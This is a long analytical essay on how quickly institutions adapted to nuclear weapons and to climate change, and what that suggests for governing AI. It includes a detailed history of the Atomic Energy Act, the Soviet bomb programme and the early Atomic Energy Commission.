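# How fast institutions adapted to nuclear weapons and to climate change, and what this suggests for AI

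## The comparison and the argument built on it

Institutional adaptation is the change of laws, agencies, treaties and professional standards in response to a new technology or danger. People often cite two cases when asking how quickly institutions could adapt to artificial intelligence (AI). After 1945 the United States, and to a lesser degree other governments, reorganised around the atomic bomb in about five years. Climate change took longer, with about thirty years between the first global climate treaty, in 1992, and rules requiring companies to tell investors about the climate risks they face.

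### The two cases

Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which releases a large amount of energy, in 1938. The next year Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission could make a weapon and that Germany might already be working on one. Singh's *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After* credits the letter with making the stakes clear enough for institutions to form around them. The US government went on to start, fund and run the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb. Scientists tested the first device in New Mexico in July 1945. In August American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Most of the public and most governments learned on the same day that the weapon existed and that it worked. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war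 since.

Global warming had no such day. Chemists and physicists worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C. In 1988 the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the published science for governments. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), its founding task already covered elements for a possible future climate convention. A separate negotiating committee took over the policy side in 1990, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), and produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed at the Rio de Janeiro summit in 1992. The convention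 set no binding limits on emissions. Binding limits came later, for developed countries only, and disclosure rules for companies came later still.

### Transformative AI and short timelines

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level mental abilities. A system could be transformative without thinking like a person, and one that matched people at every mental task would not be transformative until people used it widely. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also compares advanced AI to the industrial and agricultural revolutions, but notes that those took hundreds or thousands of years, while a change driven by advanced AI might take decades or less.

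People with short timelines think transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years. Forecasters disagree widely about this, partly because they mean different things by "arrive." It can mean the day a laboratory has a capable enough system or the day its effects show up in the economy. Institutions might have years between the two, or almost no time.

### The argument in five premises

The pieces of the argument turn up separately in writing on AI policy. Put together, they run like this:

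1. Governments rebuilt their institutions around the atomic bomb in about five years.
2. Governments, regulators and companies took about thirty years to integrate climate change into their ordinary work.
3. Identifiable features of the two problems explain why one process was so much faster.
4. AI shares the relevant features of one case more than those of the other.
5. Transformative AI will arrive by a given date.

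Conclusion: institutions will, or will not, adapt to AI in time.

An optimist bases premise 4 on the response to nuclear weapons, while a pessimist bases it on the response to climate change. Here, "nuclear pace" means major national reorganisation within about five years, and "climate pace" means integration over about thirty years.

Institutions adapt in time if *s* + *p* ≤ *a*, where *s* is the date the clock starts, *p* is the pace in years and *a* is the date transformative AI arrives. Suppose the clock started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Adaptation would then finish in 2027 at the nuclear pace and in 2052 at the climate pace. For somebody who expects transformative AI in 2035, the two paces give opposite answers, so the conclusion depends on premises 3 and 4. For somebody who expects it in 2060, both paces are fast enough, and the choice of analogy hardly matters. On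 short timelines, the starting date matters as much as the choice of analogy, and it gets far less attention than it should. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the nuclear pace is fast enough with a clock that started in 2022 but too slow with one that started in 2026.

Premises 1 and 2 also use different measures. The five-year figure is based on new agencies, laws and commands, while the thirty-year figure is based on the spread of a concern into bodies that exist for other purposes, such as financial regulators. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two figures.

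The argument makes two further assumptions that the numbered list leaves out. One is that institutions must adapt to AI at one of these two speeds, or somewhere between them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, gives reason to doubt this. Chesterman holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. His examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities, which he traces to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though it opened in 1957, well outside the five years. He warns that governments still find it hard to act on climate change, a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific agreement. He describes AI as moving fast, with no consensus and even less willingness to coordinate. On that description, AI has had neither a shock like the bombings nor agreed science like that on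 climate, so institutions could adapt more slowly than in either case.

The other assumption is that institutions only have to adapt once. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI systems that speed up AI research could squeeze years of expected progress into months, and that new rules could be obsolete within months of taking effect. Neither earlier case had quite this problem, since bombs grew vastly more powerful after 1945 but did not design their successors.

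### Who draws on the bomb, and for what

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison with nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. People use it to argue both for restraining AI development and for accelerating it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023, modelled on the institutions governments built after Hiroshima, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea. Gibbons quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended racing to advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

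*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the scholarly work. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that engages seriously with a nuclear case or theory and makes recommendations for AI. She found 43 such works and sorted them by the problem they address.

Some researchers study the early development and governance of a transformative technology, mostly the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe see 1944 to 1951 as a rare opening, when leading figures seriously discussed handing atomic technology to an international body. The best-known proposal, the Baruch Plan that the United States put to the UN in 1946, failed. Ord argues that because Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, AI developers should not put off safety work in the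 belief that secrecy will preserve their lead.

Another group works on international security risks and strategy. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combine the logic of an arms race and a patent race and find that spending on safety can raise overall risk, because it encourages rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. O'Keefe bases the "Chips for Peace" proposal on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of key inputs to states that stay out.

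A third set of authors proposes international institutions and agreements, very often modeled on the IAEA. Hatz finds that most of them also dwell on the model's limits. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, which can be counted and weighed, because it can be copied freely and changes quickly. Several authors therefore treat advanced computer chips as AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, since chips are physical objects that few companies make. The remaining works concern domestic safety regulation and use bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants, as models. Their proposals include liability rules like those for reactor operators and a requirement that developers show risks stay below a set threshold before proceeding. Hatz considers this group quite optimistic.

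All four areas are about what to build or avoid building, not how long institutions took to change. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" raise speed as an objection, arguing that the technology would outrun any international body. The literature one would expect to support premise 1 therefore mostly addresses other questions, and the five-year figure has to rest on the record of what governments did after 1945 and when.

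Many critics reject the comparison. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider the differences more significant than the similarities. AI serves general purposes, and private firms lead its development (in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two). AI has also not yet caused mass deaths, whereas nuclear governance, they write, was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a columnist argues that the most important difference is that the US government ran the bomb project from the beginning and controlled the technology afterwards.

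Some of Hatz's authors add that the world reacted to Hiroshima with a unity that AI has not produced. That contrast is probably too simple. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a journal paper on the history of the bomb, points out that people at the time disagreed about whether nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence.

### Who draws on climate change, and for what

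Writers who turn to climate policy more often focus on its slowness. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) criticizes loopholes, competing interests and slow policymaking, in the hope that AI regulators can avoid the same problems. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* is by someone who watched climate change go from a niche to a mainstream concern in capital markets over decades, and who now sees AI investors waiting in the same way for others to go first. This view from inside the financial industry is close to premise 2.

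Others want to copy parts of the international response to climate change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* uses the IPCC as a model for how a scientific field can reach agreement that governments will use. The UN has already moved in this direction with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that climate science bodies help governments act together when they balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy, and decline when they lose that balance. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) starts from the concern that a binding AI treaty may be unachievable, and borrows the 2015 Paris climate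 agreement's mix of voluntary national commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals.

The climate comparison also leads people to opposite conclusions about urgency. Resources for the Future's *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe justifies strong policy. The worst climate risks lie decades or centuries off, but some AI experts place the worst AI risks within several years, so the paper calls for work on AI to begin immediately. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* uses the same history to recommend patience, building organisations, cultivating relationships with people in power and expecting a long campaign. That advice is sensible if AI's dangers unfold over decades, but if they arrive sooner,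 it amounts to recommending a response as slow as the one to climate change.

Institutions for AI could draw on both the nuclear and climate precedents. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, in The Indian Express, proposes an IPCC-style body to establish facts and IAEA-type verification for the most capable systems. The argument about speed, however, depends on premise 4, which requires AI to resemble one case more than the other.

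### What an analogy can do without close similarity

Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons are very different. It gives analysts terms, such as deterrence and stability, for stating exactly how the strategic situation around AI differs. It also provides warnings, including about successful nuclear policies that would fail for AI because of those differences. And it makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people once put equally bold ones to Churchill and Roosevelt. This is a good answer to critics who think that listing differences is enough to dismiss the analogy.

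A poor match can still supply a vocabulary or a warning, but the five-premise argument uses the past to predict how many years institutions will need, and that requires cases that match in whatever set the pace. Hatz repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed: history has no control group, and the bomb is a sample of one. Adding climate change makes a sample of two, and the two cases differ in suddenness, military importance, the number of countries and firms involved, and the cost of acting. A single pair cannot show which of these differences explains why institutions adapted at different speeds.

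Premise 4 requires less similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than critics of the analogy tend to assume, though. The fact that a model is software and a warhead is metal counts against the premise only if it changes how fast governments can act, for instance by making inspection harder to organise. Private control of AI is more likely to matter, because in 1945 the US government was reorganising around a technology it already owned.

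## What counts as adaptation, and how to date its start and end

The usual figures for how long institutions took to adapt, five years for nuclear weapons and thirty for climate change, can't be compared because they use different end points and different kinds of starting dates.

### Four levels

Institutions can adapt at four levels. A mandate exists once some body has the job of dealing with the issue. A rule exists once a binding law, regulation or treaty obligation is in force. Capacity means having the staff, money, equipment and knowledge to do the job. Integration means that bodies set up for other purposes take the issue into account in their routine work, as when a bank supervisor asks about flood risk during an ordinary inspection.

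Governments often reach the levels in that order, but a country can have one without the others. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many of them because of lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had legal authority over toys but employed only one full-time toy tester. The law professor Gary Marchant, quoted in Dickinson (2026), *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the broader claim that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. That is one reason they turn for guidance to the industries they oversee.

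The UK government launched its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute's skilled researchers test advanced models, sometimes before release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release, so it relies on what developers agree to share. Its mandate is also easy to change. Chesterman points out that both the UK and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes within about two years of the 2023 summit that launched them.

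Adaptation may not be finished when a government adopts a rule, because the next government could undo it. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest AI training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States has also retreated from climate rules it had adopted.

Institutions sometimes reach the levels out of order. The EU's AI Act banned certain uses of AI from February 2025, but member states had until August to name the authorities that would enforce the bans.

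Voluntary promises are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 summit, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. Most such risk management is still voluntary. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, argues that soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that no court enforces, is a flawed way to govern AI but better than the alternatives. Soft law should not count as a rule, because a company can drop a voluntary framework without breaking any law. If it did count, institutions would have adapted to AI within a few years. Soft law can still be evidence of integration if it changes how people do their routine work, though outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has.

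### Where the time goes

The delay before institutions adapt has four parts: recognising the problem, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and seeing an effect. Economists have long divided the delays in monetary policy in much the same way.

All four are visible in a case the American sociologist William Ogburn analysed in 1922, compensation for workers hurt in industrial accidents. Under the older law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident or that the danger was an ordinary risk of the job. Ogburn judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870 accidents were common enough to need a better system. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Alabama weakened one of the employers' defences in 1885, so some lawmakers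 had recognised the problem by then. Yet no American state had a compensation law in force before 1910, and 40 had one by 1920.

On these dates, recognition took between 15 and 35 years, the decision another 25, and the spread of the laws across most of the country only 10. Accidents fell quickly, becoming roughly half as frequent between 1912 and 1917 in a group of iron and steel plants that made up about a quarter of the industry. Ogburn attributed only part of this drop to the new laws, since employers had other reasons to avoid losing good workers.

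None of the four levels captures this last part of the delay. An agency can have a mandate, a rule and trained staff while people are still hurt at the same rate. The effect of such measures may be unusually hard to see with AI because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in real use.

### Three starting dates

We can start measuring adaptation time at a warning, when scientists or engineers first make a serious case that a danger exists; at a demonstration, when a public event shows that the danger or the technology is real; or at a commitment, when governments formally promise to act.

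An invented case shows how much this choice matters. Suppose chemists report in 1970 that a common solvent damages the kidneys. In 1982 a leak poisons a town's water, and in 1984 the government signs a treaty promising to control the solvent. It gives the job to its environment agency in 1985, and a binding limit takes effect in 1987. By 1992 the agency has enough inspectors and laboratories. By 2014 banks, insurers and planning offices routinely check for the solvent.

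| Years counted from | Mandate (1985) | Rule (1987) | Capacity (1992) | Integration (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (1970) | 15 | 17 | 22 | 44 |
| Demonstration (1982) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| Commitment (1984) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 30 |

The government took 3, 5 or 17 years to bring in the rule, depending on the start date chosen, so the longest estimate is nearly six times the shortest. The longest is fifteen times the shortest for the mandate, but less than one and a half times for integration, because moving the start date by a decade or so matters less in a process that takes decades.

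The table also contains both familiar figures. The country had a rule five years after the demonstration, which is the nuclear pace, and reached integration thirty years after the commitment, which is the climate pace. The usual figures are also timed from a demonstration for nuclear weapons and from a commitment for climate change. The invented dates prove nothing about the real cases, but they show that a gap between five and thirty years could appear with no difference in speed. Anyone who explains the gap by politics or by the suddenness of the bomb first has to work out how much of it comes from how the years are counted.

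Which date to use depends on the question. Counting from the warning shows whether institutions used the time they had, counting from the demonstration shows how they respond to a shock, and counting from the commitment shows how fast a government moves after it commits. The commitment date makes governments that stall look faster, because the years before they commit aren't counted. The weakness of the warning date is that people choose it in hindsight, when they know which warnings were right, and often have several to choose from. For climate change, one could argue for the nineteenth century or for 1979.

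### Neighbouring ideas

Institutional adaptation is different from the spread of a technology. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people use AI. These figures measure use, and a country can have many users but no regulator. Institutions can also adapt before a technology spreads, as the United States did when it reorganised its government around the atomic bomb while no other country had one.

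Ogburn called the delay he studied "cultural lag." In his account, material conditions such as factories and forests usually change first, and the laws, customs and beliefs that people use to cope with them change later. The period between the two changes is one of maladjustment. His concept covers families, religion and morals as well as laws and agencies.

Ogburn measured lag from the date when a society needed to change, which he had to estimate. For industrial accidents, he took the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870, applied a death rate from the 1910s of about one per thousand, and judged that the resulting 3,500 deaths a year were enough to justify compensation laws. Someone who set the bar at 1,000 deaths, or 10,000, would get a different lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that critics attacked the concept of cultural lag for this kind of subjectivity,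 and that it survived partly because it let social scientists look impartial while taking sides. It had a brief revival with the arrival of atomic power. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, goes further and finds the hypothesis neither scientifically nor theoretically sound. Among other things, she objects that it presumes the parts of a culture ought to fit together and that change means progress. Counting from a dated event avoids having to estimate when change was needed, but the choice of event can alter the measured lag just as much.

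The pacing problem is the idea that law changes more slowly than technology. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes as saying that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." This comparison is loose, because computing power and legal change are not measured in the same units, and most laws do not need rewriting whenever chips get faster. Marchant makes a more careful case in his chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). He documents rapid growth in computing power and biological knowledge, and argues separately that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades. If he is right, the speed at which institutions adapted in the 1940s may be a poor guide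 to how fast the same institutions can adapt now.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea of a pacing problem to AI. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while lawmakers are still working on the text. A pacing problem depends on how fast both the technology and the institutions change, whereas the time to adapt measures only the institutions' speed. A government that built a capable AI regulator in five years would have moved fast by historical standards but would still have a pacing problem.

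The technology scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around the technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct control. Collingridge's dilemma therefore predicts slow recognition of harms while a technology is young and slow decisions once it is established.

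Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his answer to it. He wanted societies to keep several options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to favour many small units over a few large ones. AI is developing against this advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a small number of models underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education, where a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it and repairs after deployment disrupt users.

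### Rules that come too early or measure the wrong thing

A quick rule helps only if it is sound, though the language of lag and pace makes speed itself seem like a virtue. Governments have often tied rules to something that later changed. One of Marchant's examples in Marchant and colleagues is American air pollution law. Congress tied the requirements for polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency changed it, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd. This problem was foreseeable without predicting any scientific breakthrough, because the statute itself required the updates.

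AI already has a similar case. Some governments decide which models need extra safeguards by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power to answer questions. This extra computing power does not count towards the training total, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. Bengio and colleagues say this "may challenge the effectiveness" of such thresholds. Their cautious wording seems fair, since training still matters a great deal.

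Dickinson argues against technology-specific law in general. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and their guesses can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect the large firms that help write the rules. Rulemaking in the United States has also become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating existing rules, a problem lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would mostly leave new technologies to general law on harm, contract and fraud, which courts can apply to any technology. If this is right, a country with no AI statute may have adapted well, because its courts already handle AI cases in their ordinary work, which would be integration without a mandate or a new rule.

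Ogburn's accident case is a serious problem for this view. Negligence law was the sort of general law Dickinson has in mind, and American courts and legislatures adjusted it for decades, but it still failed injured workers. In the first decade of the twentieth century, after New York had passed a law to make suing easier, insurers there paid in about one of every eight reported injuries. The courts themselves had also developed the defences that employers used against these claims. General law can adapt in the wrong direction, and the people harmed may wait a long time for a statute. Dickinson does allow for new laws that are rare, modest and general, and workers' compensation might qualify.

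*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses finance theory to make a narrower case for delay. When a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on the way, the option to wait has value, and changing the rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong. The argument depends on the information arriving before the harm does and while control is still possible. Collingridge doubted that control would still be possible by then. Chesterman gives examples on both sides. A 2001 moratorium set back American stem-cell research, and two decades of inaction on social media left governments struggling with the harms. Bengio and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma," since acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed.

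Both mistakes would matter less if governments could correct their rules quickly. A study of adaptation should therefore measure how long a government takes to fix a bad rule as well as how long it takes to adopt one, because fixing it can take much longer. Chesterman cites the American computer-crime law of 1984, which on a literal reading made it a crime to visit non-work websites on an employer's computer. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, 37 years later.

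## What governments built within five years of Hiroshima

The five-year figure counts from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. It has the best chance of holding for national governments, which could act without waiting for a treaty. The main steps in the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were:

| Step | Date | Months after Hiroshima | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Special Committee on the bomb | 20 August 1945 | under 1 | Mandate |
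| US Strategic Air Command | 21 March 1946 | 7 | Mandate |
| US Atomic Energy Act | 1 August 1946 | 12 | Rule |
| British Atomic Energy Act | 6 November 1946 | 15 | Rule |
| Atomic Energy Commission takes over the Manhattan Project | 1 January 1947 | 17 | Mandate, with inherited capacity |
| British ministers decide to make a bomb | 8 January 1947 | 17 | Mandate |
| US National Security Act | 26 July 1947 | 24 | Rule |
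| US aircraft detect the first Soviet test | 3 September 1949 | 49 | Capacity |
| NSC-68, a US strategy paper | 14 April 1950 | 56 | Integration, as a proposal |

The three governments had all their mandates and rules in place within two years of Hiroshima, so five years is too long an estimate for those. It is about right for capacity. Integration took slightly longer, since President Truman did not adopt NSC-68 as policy until 30 September 1950, nearly two months past the five-year mark.

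### The Soviet order of August 1945

Stalin's government moved first. Two weeks after Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee (1945), the small wartime body through which he ran the country, set up a Special Committee to supervise all work on uranium, from prospecting for ore to building a bomb. Stalin's police chief, Lavrenti Beria, headed it. The same order created an agency, the First Main Directorate, to run the laboratories and factories. The Special Committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the Directorate should take over. It had its own staff and State Bank account. It also decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and the state planners had to budget those amounts. No other organisation could interfere or even ask about the work without permission from the top.

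One document therefore provided both the mandate and the means, and no legislature had to agree to it. But the Soviet programme was already three years old. In September 1942 the same body, the State Committee of Defence, had issued *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which told the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Hiroshima turned this small programme into the state's highest priority.

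The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after the order to build it. This is probably the clearest example of how fast governments moved on nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship copying a weapon it knew would work, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

### Writing the Atomic Energy Act

American officials had also started before Hiroshima. EBSCO's reference article traces the first bill to plans from the wartime science agency that the engineer Vannevar Bush directed. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, reworked those plans into a draft law. On 19 July 1945, three days after the first test and 18 days before Hiroshima, the draft went to the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised the secretary of war on atomic policy.

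The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) record disagreements, before the public knew that the bomb existed, over issues that Congress would debate for the next year. The draft gave four of the nine seats on a new atomic commission to Army and Navy officers. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted only civilians. Royall answered that the field was mainly military and that Congress would act faster if the commission's membership reflected this. Conant also disliked the commission's sweeping powers over research, and the members agreed that it should have to set an amount of material or energy below which universities could work freely. Bush found the censorship clauses too broad and wanted scientists to be free to publish anything that did not endanger national security.

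The early draft allowed the administration to move quickly. Truman asked Congress for legislation on 3 October 1945, 58 days after Hiroshima, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the lawyers' bill. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a Washington dispatch in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported that by 7 September Senator Brien McMahon had already introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had proposed a joint committee of both houses to investigate the bomb.

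General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in the House for the May-Johnson bill alongside Bush and Conant. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. Bush and Conant had tried to narrow this kind of power in July. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer accepted the bill, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings.

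Many lower-ranking Manhattan Project scientists opposed the May-Johnson bill. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) describes how they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and pressed for civilian control. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who objected that the bill would have the government judge how best to carry out research. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the bill because they agreed with the scientists that it gave the military too much power over the technology's future.

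McMahon, who now chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, held daily hearings until 20 December and then introduced a substitute bill. It put a small commission of full-time civilians in charge of the whole enterprise, including custody of the weapons. Groves objected to the weak security provisions, the small military role and civilian custody. He also thought that part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Truman changed sides. In a letter to McMahon dated 1 February 1946, he called the subject one of "paramount importance and urgency" and supported an all-civilian commission (Truman 1946).

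That month the Canadian government revealed that a Soviet spy ring had been gathering atomic information, and McMahon had to compromise. Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the commission. This became the Military Liaison Committee, a group of officers whom the commission had to keep informed and who could make recommendations but had no final authority. Congress also added strict secrecy provisions. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July. A conference of the two houses removed most of the substantive amendments, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

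Because it was drafted in advance, the bill reached Congress in two months, but the argument over it took another ten, and Congress passed a rival bill instead. The drafters had known since July 1945 that military seats were contentious. They kept a military role partly because Royall expected it to speed the bill through Congress, but it became the main reason the bill failed.

### What the secrecy clauses did

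The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* acknowledges that the field involves unknown factors and that any law on it will need revising from time to time. Congress did not overhaul the Act until 1954, and by then its secrecy clauses had caused two problems.

The people responsible for the bomb had trouble finding out how many the country had. When the scientists on the commission's General Advisory Committee asked, a commissioner recited the figures aloud and the members closed their notebooks. The figures were accurate only to within 20 percent. Congress knew less. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a speech McMahon gave in January 1949, just after he became chairman of the joint committee that oversaw the commission. McMahon, the principal author of the Act, said he did not know how many bombs the United States had or how fast it was making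 them.

The other problem was with Britain. The two countries had built the bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, but American officials now told the British that the new Act prevented any exchange of technical information. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, that nobody had ever told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the agreement, so Congress had passed the Act without knowing what the government had promised Britain.

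Britain was already building its own institutions. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, had formed a small committee of ministers on the bomb in August 1945, and the government set up a research establishment at Harwell the next year. The British Act of November 1946 gave the minister of supply powers over atomic production and research. In January 1947 six ministers decided to make a bomb without consulting the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of the decision only in May 1948. The American cut-off strengthened the case for a British weapon, but it was probably not the main reason, since ministers already thought that a great power had to have the bomb. Britain set up its laws and institutions almost as fast as the United States did, but it did not test a bomb until October 1952, more than seven years after Hiroshima.

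### What the Commission inherited

The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) gave Congress its first report after about four weeks in charge. Truman had named the five commissioners on 28 October 1946. They first met on 13 November, spent two weeks touring the laboratories and factories, and took over at midnight on 31 December. The commission inherited more than 5,000 direct employees, more than 50,000 contractor staff and $501 million from the Manhattan Project. It had to commit over half of the money at once to contracts and other obligations it had taken on. The commissioners kept the wartime security rules in force, told staff to carry on as before and relied largely on the Army's budget estimates.

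No government could have created an organisation of that size in 17 months. The Army had built it during the war and the Act changed who was in charge, so the takeover is a poor measure of how fast a state can build capacity. Even so, the commission found much of what it had inherited in poor condition.

Hewlett and Duncan describe Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, as a shell of its wartime self. Most of the well-known scientists had left in 1945, and the housing was intolerable. When the General Advisory Committee met in February 1947, Oppenheimer, its chairman, compared the situation with a list of opportunities that he and other scientists had drawn up in September 1945. Since then, nobody had seriously explored new weapons or built a new reactor. Only the production of radioactive isotopes for research had met expectations. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos,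 had sent the new commission a research plan soon after it was formed, but the only person at its small headquarters who knew about weapons was Robert Bacher, the one scientist among the five commissioners.

Politics made the delay worse. Truman had appointed the commissioners while the Senate was in recess, so they still needed its approval. Opponents accused the chairman, David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, of communist sympathies or too much faith in big government. The fight lasted until 9 April 1947, 20 months after Hiroshima. Until then, the commissioners put off talks with union leaders and avoided speaking publicly on policy.

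Six days before that vote, Lilienthal briefed Truman at the White House. The written report left the number of available bombs blank, and Lilienthal supplied it aloud. It was probably seven. According to the report, none of them was assembled, the civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements. Hewlett and Duncan write that Truman was visibly shocked. The rest of the news was also bad. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were in precarious condition, the process for extracting plutonium wasted uranium, and a few critical bomb parts were scarce. Engineers at Sandia in New Mexico prepared weapons in a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings and a few newer ones.

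The commission spent the next three years turning an improvised wartime operation into an industry. It authorised two new reactors at Hanford, overhauled the old ones and enlarged the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In the spring of 1948 it tested more efficient designs in the Pacific, which allowed it to double the stockpile. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives lower estimates of the number of bombs at the time than Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics.

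| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The lower figures fit better with what Lilienthal told Truman. Between 1947 and 1950 the stockpile grew 23-fold according to the lower figures and about 12-fold according to the higher ones. In both series, the government had very few bombs for the first two years after Hiroshima, despite a new law and a famous agency, and reached the hundreds between the third and fifth years.

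### Strategic Air Command and the detection of Soviet tests

Bombs also needed aircraft and crews. The Army Air Forces created Strategic Air Command in March 1946 to carry out long-range bombing. At first only one of its bomber groups had aircraft that could carry the atomic bomb, and two years later the whole command was still unready. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, and war seemed close. According to *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (Meilinger, 2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the head of the command, General George Kenney, how ready his force was, and he appeared ill informed. The Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, then sent the aviator Charles Lindbergh to inspect the command. Lindbergh reported that its people lacked basic skills and had too little experience of their primary mission.

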